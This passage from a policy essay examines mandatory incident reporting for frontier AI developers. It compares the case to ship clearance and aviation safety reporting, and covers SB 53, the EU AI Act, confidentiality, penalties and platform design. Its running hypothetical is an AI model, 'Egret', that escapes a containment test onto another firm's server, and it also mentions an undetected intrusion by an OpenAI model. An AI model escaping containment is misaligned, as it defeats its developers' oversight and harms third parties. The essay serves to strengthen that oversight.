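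The draft SAFE AI Act would narrow this gap by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. If the law gave the evaluators a right to see incident logs, they could compare the logs with the reports submitted through the window and ask about every discrepancy. This would be the closest AI equivalent to port State control. It would also help put into practice the approach behind SB 53, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while public bodies verify what they say.

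Even a government evaluator would depend on the company's records. OpenAI missed the July intrusion, so an official working on site and reading the same alerts might have missed it too. But evaluators can test in advance whether the monitoring works, as METR has done at OpenAI and intends to do again. If the monitoring turned out to be poor, the authority would know not to treat an empty incident log as evidence that nothing had happened.

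### Approval to release a model

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This approval would be something like port clearance. The authority could ask for a complete list of incidents during the model's development and withhold approval until it received one. Penhallow intends to sell Egret in the EU, so a similar rule there would give it a strong reason to file.

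Requiring a list of incidents for release approval would give a developer more reason to file than to file truthfully. The requirement guarantees that the authority receives a list, just as port clearance guarantees a cargo manifest, but an official who knows nothing of Egret's escape can't notice that it is missing. The developer may also fear that the authority will refuse approval if the list is complete. The requirement would be most informative if officials could compare the list with reports from evaluators or victims.

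Timing is another weakness, because a ship asks for clearance at every port, often several times a month, while a developer releases only a few major models a year. Egret escaped on day 40, and Penhallow might not apply for approval until months later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests on finished models, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Urgent reports would still need a 72-hour deadline, and the application for release would serve as a later check that none was missing.

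Refusal is also harder to target than in a port. Customs can hold one container of the *Ansgar*'s cargo and release the rest. An agency that blocked a model worth billions of dollars because of an incomplete incident report would face enormous pressure to relent, and the developer would know this. Smaller sanctions, such as a delay of a few days for each unanswered question, would be more credible.

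Release approval would have given the authority no hold over the unreleased model mainly responsible for the July incident, and a company that never released a model would need no approval. The authority could gain some hold over unreleased models by considering a company's whole record when it applied to release anything. If Penhallow had concealed an escape by a research model, the authority could then hold up its next commercial product. Shipping has a precedent for judging the company as well as the ship. After a trial in 2025, the Tokyo agreement began publishing quarterly lists of high-performing and under-performing companies in January 2026.

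A stricter alternative would require clearance before training. The authority could refuse to issue a model number for Penhallow's next large run until the company had completed its earlier incident reports. This would cover models a company never meant to sell. It would also let a reporting office stop research, which is a far greater power than requiring reports, and a legislature would need to justify it on grounds other than better reporting.

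## Reporting by firms that compete

Shipping lines also compete, and some of what they declare would be useful to a rival. The *Ansgar*'s crew list reveals very little, but its cargo declaration names the companies sending and receiving the goods, and another line could approach them as customers. The argument's fifth premise, that reporting places little burden on the reporter, holds for ships partly because authorities keep such data confidential.

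The European Union's regulation on maritime single windows requires governments to keep commercial information confidential, give each authority only the data it needs for its own work, and delete the data once they no longer need it. Governments publish ships' arrival and departure times, so a rival can learn when a ship docked but not whose containers it unloaded. They make an exception for ships with sensitive cargo whose movements could create a security risk.

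Confidentiality would protect Penhallow, the company whose model Egret escaped from a test, less than it protects shipping companies. A crew list contains no admission of fault, but a report of the escape would show the authority that Penhallow's test environment had failed. The report might also describe how the company's safeguards work, and it could help the owner of the other server to sue. Penhallow may fear the authority, which would see the report despite any confidentiality rule, as much as it fears its rivals.

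People in shipping also misreport when telling the truth would cost them money. For instance, a shipper can avoid the rules for dangerous goods by describing fireworks as toys.

### When hiding an incident pays

A simple model of Penhallow's decision needs three quantities:

- r is the loss if the incident becomes known, from lost customers, lawsuits and secrets that rivals learn.
- f is the extra penalty for having concealed it.
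- p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway.

If Penhallow reports, it loses r. If it hides the incident, its expected loss is p × (r + f). Reporting is cheaper when

p > r / (r + f)

Suppose r is $100 million. This is only an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured what disclosing an AI incident costs a developer. The answer then depends on the penalty:

| Extra penalty | Basis | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
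|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum per violation under SB 53 | 99% |
| $10 million | Maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 | 91% |
| $30 million | EU maximum for a company with $1 billion in turnover | 77% |
| $1.5 billion | EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover | 6% |

California's penalty section allows only the Attorney General to sue, and only a large frontier developer can face the penalty (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but this section sets no penalty if it doesn't. For that company f is zero, so under the model it would report only if exposure were certain.

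An analysis for the California Legislature lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's amendments. The cut made less difference than it seems to, because both amounts are small compared with a $100 million loss.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum on the company with $50 billion in turnover, the figure in the last row would rise from 6% to 40%. The fine also applies only if the Act required a report, which is doubtful for a model that a company never releases.

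The model so far assumes that a report makes the incident public. Suppose instead that the authority keeps it confidential, and that reporting costs Penhallow only c, for staff time, lawyers and closer attention from officials. The incident may still come out through a victim, and it would then cost r whether or not Penhallow had reported it. Reporting therefore costs c + p × r, hiding still costs p × (r + f), and reporting is cheaper when

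p > c / f

If the cost of reporting, c, is $200,000, reporting is cheaper for a company facing California's maximum penalty when the chance of exposure is above 20%, and for a company facing a $1.5 billion fine when it is above one in 7,500. If c is $2 million, hiding is always cheaper in California, because reporting costs twice the maximum penalty. Confidentiality makes a small penalty more effective only if reporting is also cheap.

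Both versions leave out customers' reaction to a cover-up, which they may punish more severely than the original failure. If that cost Penhallow another $100 million, the 99% in the first row would fall to about 50%, so in California reputational damage could matter far more than the fine. Companies also report for reasons other than money, as Anthropic did when it told the government about its AI model's visa applications even though they had done no damage. Finally, both versions count only the company's own losses. A report might prevent an accident at another developer, but Penhallow gains nothing from that, so even a company that calculated perfectly would report too rarely.

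Nobody knows p either, and it varies with the kind of violation. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not publishing risk ratings that OpenAI had promised in its safety framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog could make this allegation because the framework and the safety documents for each model are public. It could not have noticed a missing incident report, because incident reports are confidential.

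For incidents inside a company, p depends heavily on staff. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*). Late amendments narrowed this group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), and the legislative analysis records that contractors lost their protection. If Penhallow had hired a contractor to run the test that Egret escaped from, SB 53 would not have protected that person for speaking up.

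### Protecting secrets and protecting people

SB 53 protects a developer's secrets more than it protects the developer from blame. Its reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't get them through a public-records request. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. According to CalMatters, even legislators may receive redacted copies.

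But that section does not stop the Attorney General from using a report as evidence that the developer broke the law, or a victim from seeking it in a lawsuit. Aviation regulators have gone further and tried to make it safer for people to report honestly.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

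The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send a report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and returns that part to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Its analysts then delete any other details that might identify the people involved.

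FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the reporter gets in return. The agency will not use a report in enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
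- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who suspects that someone else noticed the mistake therefore gains by reporting it. In the model's terms, the FAA lowers r for people who report, while SB 53 relies on raising f for those who don't.

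ASRS is voluntary and protects individuals, so it is not a close match for a law that requires companies to report. Under another programme, for airlines and manufacturers, the FAA forgoes civil penalties if a company identifies, reports and corrects its own violations. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 is a closer match because it covers mandatory as well as voluntary reports. Under its principle of "just culture", employers and authorities do not punish staff for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations.

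| System | What the public can see | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| EU ship reporting | Arrival and departure times | None in the single-window regulation |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing from individual reports; an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | None in the reporting section |
| NASA's ASRS | Selected reports with identities removed | No use of reports in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents; no penalty if four conditions are met |
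| EU aviation reporting | Safety reviews based on the reports | No punishment for honest mistakes |

Both aviation systems have received more reports over time. ASRS averaged about 400 a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA now says it usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Europe's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015, the year the regulation began to apply, and 291,458 in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020).

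These figures fit the idea that people report more when they feel safe, but they don't prove it. Air traffic grew over both periods, online forms made filing easier, and the European regulation imposed new duties on companies as well as protecting their staff. There is also no comparison with the same system running without the protections in either the country or the continent. More reports could also mean more danger, though EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, treats the number of reports as a sign of safety culture.

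The accident rate in Europe fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission concluded that reporting had probably contributed, but could not separate its effect from that of everything else airlines and regulators were doing. Some governments told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. Five years after the regulation began to apply, eleven governments had not appointed a body to enforce the rules on just culture.

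An AI law could copy the protection for individuals fairly directly. The engineer who misconfigured Penhallow's test environment is in much the same position as a pilot who misheard a clearance. If the engineer expects to be fired for the mistake, the company may never learn of it.

Protecting the company is harder to justify. Penhallow may have chosen its test environment to save money, which is different from a momentary slip. A waiver of California's penalties would be worth at most $1 million per violation, much less than the cost of the lawsuits and bad publicity the company fears. A legislature could do more by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to prove their case from logs and witnesses. The company would then be no worse off in court for having reported, and victims could still use any evidence they would have had without the report.

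### Anonymity among a few companies

A pilot's report is hard to trace because thousands of other pilots could have written it. Few companies pass the compute threshold in SB 53, so removing a developer's name from a report does much less to hide who filed it.

Suppose ten companies qualify, and each detail in a published account rules out half of the remaining candidates. Four details are enough to identify the company. Identifying one pilot among 100,000 would take 17 such details. An account of Egret's escape might mention that the model was still in training, that it reached another firm's server and stayed there for an hour, and that this happened in the spring of 2027. Anyone who follows the industry might need only two of these details to identify the company.

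Competitors can also use totals to work out how many incidents their rivals reported. If California's annual summary records five incidents and Larkfield filed two of them, Larkfield knows that its rivals filed three. If only two companies filed reports that year, each can calculate the other's exact total.

European aviation law requires removing the organisation's name and any detail that could reveal it. For frontier AI, following that rule strictly might leave only a count of incidents. Even in aviation, the European Commission found that people could sometimes recognise who was involved from the circumstances described, especially in small organisations. An AI company's containment testing team may also be small, so colleagues might easily guess which engineer had reported a problem.

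A law that covered smaller developers, cloud providers and outside evaluators would make it harder to tell which firm had filed a given report. But the most serious incidents would still tend to come from the few developers with the most capable models, so an authority should not promise those developers anonymity in published accounts. It can promise to keep a report confidential, or to publish only an agreed part of it.

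### What to publish

The TWA 514 crash is a strong argument for sharing incident reports, because another airline already had the information that could have saved the passengers. Suppose Penhallow's model Egret escaped through a flaw in a test program that Larkfield also uses. If Penhallow reports the flaw and the authority tells nobody, Larkfield's model may escape in the same way.

SB 53 could leave California in that position. The state may pass a report to certain agencies and officials, but other developers are not among them. The annual summary would arrive months too late to serve as a warning. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

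Publication can also show whether the reporting system works. When every report is secret, outsiders can't tell if a developer is reporting late or if the authority is ignoring what it receives. Rishi Bommasani, whose Stanford University group tracks AI transparency, found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents before SB 53 took effect. A report he helped lead for California's governor, cited by CalMatters, calls transparency a key to public trust in AI.

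The first argument for secrecy is that publishing every report would expose companies to the loss that confidentiality was supposed to prevent, so they would report less or in vaguer terms. This matters most for near misses inside a company, because there may be no victim to reveal them. A published report might also help an attacker exploit the same weakness before other developers had fixed it, and it could give rivals valuable details of how a model works even when the incident was trivial.

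These arguments apply to different parts of a report. TWA's pilots needed to know that the clearance was easy to misunderstand, but did not need the other airline's name. An authority could warn developers about the flawed test program within days, through a private channel, and leave out everything about Egret. It could publish the warning once the developers had repaired the flaw.

The authority could name Penhallow when the incident had harmed someone outside the company. The server's owner already knows about the intrusion, so naming the company reveals less than it would for an internal near miss. The authority could keep near misses confidential, apart from the technical lesson. Every year it should publish how many reports it received, how many were late and what it did about them. With so few developers, rivals could learn something even from those totals, but without them nobody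 could judge the authority's performance.

### What rivals may tell one another

Penhallow could also warn Larkfield directly. American lawyers have reason to be careful about this because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

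A warning about a flaw in a test program would probably be legal under antitrust law, since each company would still set its own prices and release dates. An agreement to delay both companies' models until they had fixed the flaw would be much riskier, because a court might treat it as a restriction on output. Public safety might not justify the agreement, since courts applying the rule of reason weigh only benefits to competition.

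The uncertainty discourages even the safer kind of sharing. Companies lost some official reassurance when US agencies withdrew several sets of guidelines. These included health-care policies on information sharing, which firms in other industries had treated as applying to them too, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers who can't easily let researchers call their counterparts at a rival, because each case needs its own analysis. Its authors helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in stressing the problem.

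Experience with distillation partly supports them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models this way. But the forum's director later testified that its members had discussed only how to identify the copying. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

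Cybersecurity offers a precedent for clearer rules. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Their statement could not prevent private lawsuits, but the following year Congress passed a statute that protected certain kinds of sharing from those suits as well. That protection might cover an ordinary security hole in the test program, but Congress did not write it for a model that evades human control.

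A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would extend similar protection to companies addressing listed AI security risks, including a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. The bill would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing models, if the companies notified the Justice Department first.

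This last provision is more contentious than sharing incident reports. In September, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The Trump administration dismissed the industry's request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies.

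The Justice Department resumed its business review letters on 8 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). A company can use this process to ask whether a planned arrangement raises antitrust concerns. The answer often takes months, which is reasonable for a permanent system of sharing but too slow for an urgent warning.

Mandatory reporting avoids much of this difficulty. Penhallow would report to the authority because the law required it, without any agreement with Larkfield, and the authority would decide what Larkfield needed to know. This advantage over voluntary sharing has no close parallel in ship clearance, where the authorities use the data mainly for their own work.

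The authority would still have to be careful with training-run declarations. Declaring a run doesn't mean admitting fault, so Penhallow has less reason to hide a planned run than an escape. But the declaration gives the run's dates and the model's size, which Larkfield could use to estimate when Egret would reach the market. If the companies could see each other's declarations, they could also slow down together without discussing it. Training-run declarations are therefore sensitive in much the same way as the *Ansgar*'s cargo declaration, and the authority can largely solve the problem by keeping them from competitors.

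## One platform, or several that share a format

Each country runs its own maritime single window. IMO maintains the common data set but does not receive the data ships submit, such as crew lists. The EU also kept national windows when it introduced a common data set and interface for ship reports. AI incident reporting could work the same way, with California, New York and the EU each running a platform that accepts the same file. Alternatively, developers could send everything to one platform run by a federal or international body. EU governments have spent the past year arguing about a similar choice for cyber incidents.

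### The proposed EU entry point

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to Car, in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One part would create an EU single-entry point, a platform for cyber and data incident notices run by ENISA. The Commission's slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) name five laws whose reports would have to go through it:

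- NIS2, on network and information security
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on breaches of personal data
- DORA, on IT failures and attacks at financial firms
- the CER Directive, on the resilience of organisations that provide critical services
- eIDAS, on electronic identification and signatures

Electricity and aviation rules would follow, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

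The AI Act was not on the list. The Commission put its changes to that law in a separate proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Luxembourg's regulator ILR, which handles NIS2 reports from most sectors and also supervises AI products, asked for the AI Act to be added. Its request is among the governments' comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (11 March 2026). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE also wanted it added. Under the Commission's plan, Larkfield would have to report the theft of its model weights through the new platform to comply with NIS2 and, if the AI Act also applied, again through EU SEND.

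In a European Cyber Security Organisation survey cited in the Commission's slides, 82% of respondents had to notify more than one authority of a cyber incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission estimated that a single entry point would halve reporting costs and save €41.5 million a year across 160,000 organisations covered by NIS2. That is about €260 per organisation, not counting savings under the other four laws.

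Most of industry wanted the platform. FEDMA's joint statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) calls a single entry point for breach notices "essential". The EU's data protection authorities also supported one for personal data breaches, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (March 2026).

DIGITALEUROPE supported the plan but complained that it dealt with how companies report and left most of what they report, and when, unchanged. A bank that lost customer data in a cyberattack would file its notices on one website, but it would still have four hours to file its first notice under DORA and 72 hours to report the data breach under the current GDPR.

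### Six governments object

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated an informal position paper, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026), opposing the platform.

The six governments first objected that moving reports to EU level would undermine trust. Each EU country has a computer security incident response team, which receives reports from victims of attacks and also helps them. The governments argued that companies had learned over many years to confide in these teams, and that small companies, which are the most vulnerable, would be affected most by the change.

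They also thought the platform would complicate reporting. Many countries already had working systems, and some had national reporting duties that an EU platform would not cover. Most organisations operate in only one or a few member states, so they would have to learn a new system without gaining much.

The last objection was about security. A central platform would gather sensitive information from 27 countries, including the weaknesses of private companies and public bodies, in one place. If it failed, reporting could stop across the EU.

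The Commission had already answered similar comments on 13 February, in slides published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). After a workshop with more than 150 participants from member states, it concluded that the platform could work without storing reports centrally. Existing national platforms could connect to it, and national teams would still assign case numbers, offer help and talk to victims directly.

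This answers the worry about trust well, provided the connections work, because a company could keep using the website and phoning the people it already knew. Luxembourg supported the EU platform on roughly those terms. The answer to the worry about complexity is weaker, because a company that reports to one country gains little from a connection to 26 others.

### One store of every weakness

A platform that stores no reports can still be a single point of failure, although the Commission infers "no single point of failure" from "no central data storage" in its slides. Such a platform has no archive to steal, but an intruder who controlled it could copy new reports as they passed through, and nobody could file through it during an outage.

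Encryption would reduce the risk of copying. Larkfield's software could encrypt a report so that only the receiving authority could open it, and the platform could read only the sender, the recipient and the time. But the platform could not check the fields of an encrypted report, so Larkfield's own computer would have to check them before encryption. Some information would also still be exposed. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a record that Larkfield sent the AI Office a message at three in the morning suggests that something has gone wrong there.

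Keeping reports in national systems causes a different problem. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, asked how authorities elsewhere would see a cross-border incident if the only database was in Luxembourg. Sending each of them a copy would put the report in several databases.

Dividing cyber incident reports among countries limits the damage from a leak, because a thief who breaks into the Dutch system gets mostly Dutch incidents. AI incident reports would not divide up this way, because a developer may have to report the same event to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Each office would then hold an account of the event, and a thief would only need to break into the least secure one. If five offices each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%.

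Several AI platforms would cope better with outages than one, but they could make leaks more likely. A sensible compromise is to send technical details only to a single authority that has the staff to use them, if those details would help an attacker. The other authorities would receive the date, the type of event, the harm and a reference number, and could ask for more if they needed it. Legislators would have to approve this arrangement where a statute entitles every authority to the full report.

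### National entry points instead

The six governments proposed that ENISA run only an information website. It would show companies which reports they had to file and link to the right national forms, but would not receive or store reports. Governments would then align deadlines, templates and national reporting points, and finally agree on definitions and a common set of data.

That puts the common data set last, close to the order that failed under the first EU law on maritime windows. National reporting points built before the data set exists might need rebuilding, much as ship reporting did.

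National platforms could also cost more in total. The Commission estimated that ENISA would need €6 million to build the EU platform, €500,000 for each law added later and eight staff to maintain it. A national platform for two or three laws would cost €150,000 to €1.5 million, or more if it was complex, and would need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, they would need roughly €4 million to €40 million initially and 54 to 108 staff. Some countries already have a platform, so the difference would be smaller.

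In June the Cypriot government was chairing negotiations in the Council, where national governments agree their position on EU laws. It proposed a compromise in which ENISA would run an information point and countries could set up national entry points as long as these were interoperable. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that more than a dozen governments, including Luxembourg's, supported this. Estonia suggested developing common open-source software, which would let countries keep separate platforms without each paying to design one.

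The Council was due to settle its position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time to assess the whole package, according to the Czech association AAVIT. The Council reached agreement on 21 October, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces. Each country would have a national entry point, with an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* also quotes provisions in the Council's text "towards a harmonised framework for incident notification". The word "towards" leaves open how much governments would have to harmonise.

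In a 2025 list of measures, the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, told member states to "promote and implement" single entry points at national level. Such entry points were still rare in July 2026, according to CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national internet domain registries.

The European Parliament had not agreed its position by 22 October, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. CENTR thought in July, based on the draft text, that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU-level platform. Even if Parliament prevails and the law enters into force in January 2027, the Commission's timetable gives ENISA 18 months to build the platform, so companies would not have to use it until July 2028, or January 2029 if it failed its tests.

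CENTR prefers national entry points because European companies usually report to the country where they are established, while companies from outside the EU may have to report to several. CENTR's members each answer to one country, so an EU platform would do little for them. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, but the AI Act already sends their serious incident reports under Article 55 to the AI Office, so the EU has a central recipient for reports on the most capable models. The choice between national and EU platforms matters much more for Article 73, under which a faulty medical system could require reports to six countries.

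### Accepting another authority's report

Authorities can also reduce duplication without a common platform if one accepts a report made to another. Under the Digital Omnibus, a report made under the Cyber Resilience Act would also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information. DIGITALEUROPE wants a NIS2 report to satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act as well.

American cyber law uses a similar rule. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. It recommended a model definition, deadlines and form that each agency could adopt. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to collect reports from operators of critical infrastructure. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar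 information on a similar timetable. This exception applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing the reports.

California's SB 53 lets the state designate equivalent federal rules, but it works differently. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to the text on Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services could designate the federal rule as equivalent or stricter if that rule was intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Penhallow could then declare that it intended to follow the federal rule, and a proper report to the Commerce Department would satisfy California too.

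If Penhallow reported to the Commerce Department on the fourth day, it would miss the federal deadline and so break California law, even though California's own rule allows 15 days. It could withdraw its declaration, but the stricter federal deadline would apply until it did.

The state can designate guidance documents as well as binding rules. State law would bind a company that chose to follow a designated federal guidance document, even if the federal government treated the document as voluntary. The voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October could qualify only if they set standards for incident reporting at least as strict as California's.

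Under SB 53, the federal rule also does not need to require any report to California, so the state could accept a system that left it uninformed. The state's annual summary covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and might never include an incident reported only to the federal government. The 2022 cyber statute avoids this problem by making recognition depend on an agreement to share reports. California should set the same condition before it designates a federal rule. The state already has one safeguard, because it must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

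States could recognize each other's reports more easily than they could recognize a federal rule that does not exist yet. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and a report that met New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's ordinary 15-day limit. California could therefore accept New York's report and lose nothing, as long as it received a copy. New York could not safely accept California's report, because a developer might file it on day 14. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53, which allows recognition only of federal rules.

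A report under the AI Act could not replace a state report in the same way, because the EU and the states require reports of different events. The developer could still reuse most of the file.

### Whether ten companies need a platform

The EU's cyber platform would serve at least 160,000 organisations, so a saving of €260 each would total at least €41.6 million. Far fewer organisations would report frontier AI incidents. If ten developers each had ten reportable incidents a year, and a common platform saved 20 hours of work per incident, the total saving would be 2,000 hours, about one employee's working year. By comparison, ENISA expects to need eight people to maintain the cyber platform.

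Savings for developers therefore can't justify building a special platform. A telephone line and a secure web form would serve ten companies well enough. If a government already has a platform for cyber incidents, adding AI reports to it might make sense, since the Commission estimates that adding a law costs €500,000. Article 73 is a better candidate for a platform, because it involves far more companies and authorities.

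The authorities might gain more than the developers. One of the Commission's complaints about cyber reporting is that current reports can't be compared. DORA introduced standard templates for financial firms, which send their reports to different authorities. In June 2026 the three European financial supervisors published an analysis of the major incidents of 2025. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2026) for that month summarises their findings that half of the incidents came from system failures or malfunctions and almost a third originated with outside IT suppliers. A single bank or national regulator would have had trouble seeing how much the whole sector depended on those suppliers.

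The financial supervisors did this with reports collected by separate authorities, so comparable data does not require a single place to file.

Frontier AI would produce too few reports for percentages to mean much. With five incidents in a year, one more or less in a category changes its share by 20 percentage points. A common record would be more useful for spotting connections. If Penhallow and Larkfield both named the same test program in the same field, an analyst could see at once that they might share a flaw. The analyst could also find this by reading the narratives, but would need both reports either way. If Penhallow's report went to California and Larkfield's to the AI Office, a common format would help only if the two offices could exchange them.

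Current law may prevent California from sending incident reports to the EU's AI Office, because SB 53 doesn't mention foreign authorities among the bodies with which the state may share them. Allowing regulators to share warnings with each other would do more for safety than a new reporting website.

### Who should run an AI window

An international platform is the least promising option. Governments have cooperated through IMO for sixty years without creating one even for crew lists. AI incident reports can describe weaknesses that an attacker could still exploit, and few governments would want such reports held by a body they don't control. Every participating government would also have to consent before the platform's security rules or list of recipients could change.

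An international body could still maintain the definitions and code lists without receiving any reports, as IMO does. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it already has a common framework for AI incidents, although that framework would need more compulsory fields.

In the United States, a federal platform would be more useful than a state one because it could replace separate reports to California, New York and Illinois, and a federal office could more easily call on national security expertise than a state emergency agency could. But Congress would have to pass a law, and later administrations would have to maintain the system. The Commerce Department's plan for a reporting system for training runs ended after a new president revoked the order behind it. A statute would be harder to undo, but an administration could still leave the office without staff.

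Separate state and EU platforms that share a record format are the best arrangement for now, mainly because those authorities already have the power to receive reports. The three American states could start by agreeing on a common form. SB 53 does not prevent California from asking for more than the legal minimum, so the state could add optional fields without a new law. The AI Office could accept the same fields alongside the extra ones required by its own template.

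Penhallow would then prepare one file and send each office the fields it was entitled to. The first office to receive a copy would issue an incident number, and Penhallow would put that number on every later copy. Without a shared number, an official comparing statistics from California, New York and the EU could count one escape as three.

A federal window, if Congress later created one, could take over the same record and incident numbers. Developers would send their reports to a new address, and the states could keep their own forms ready in case the federal service closed.
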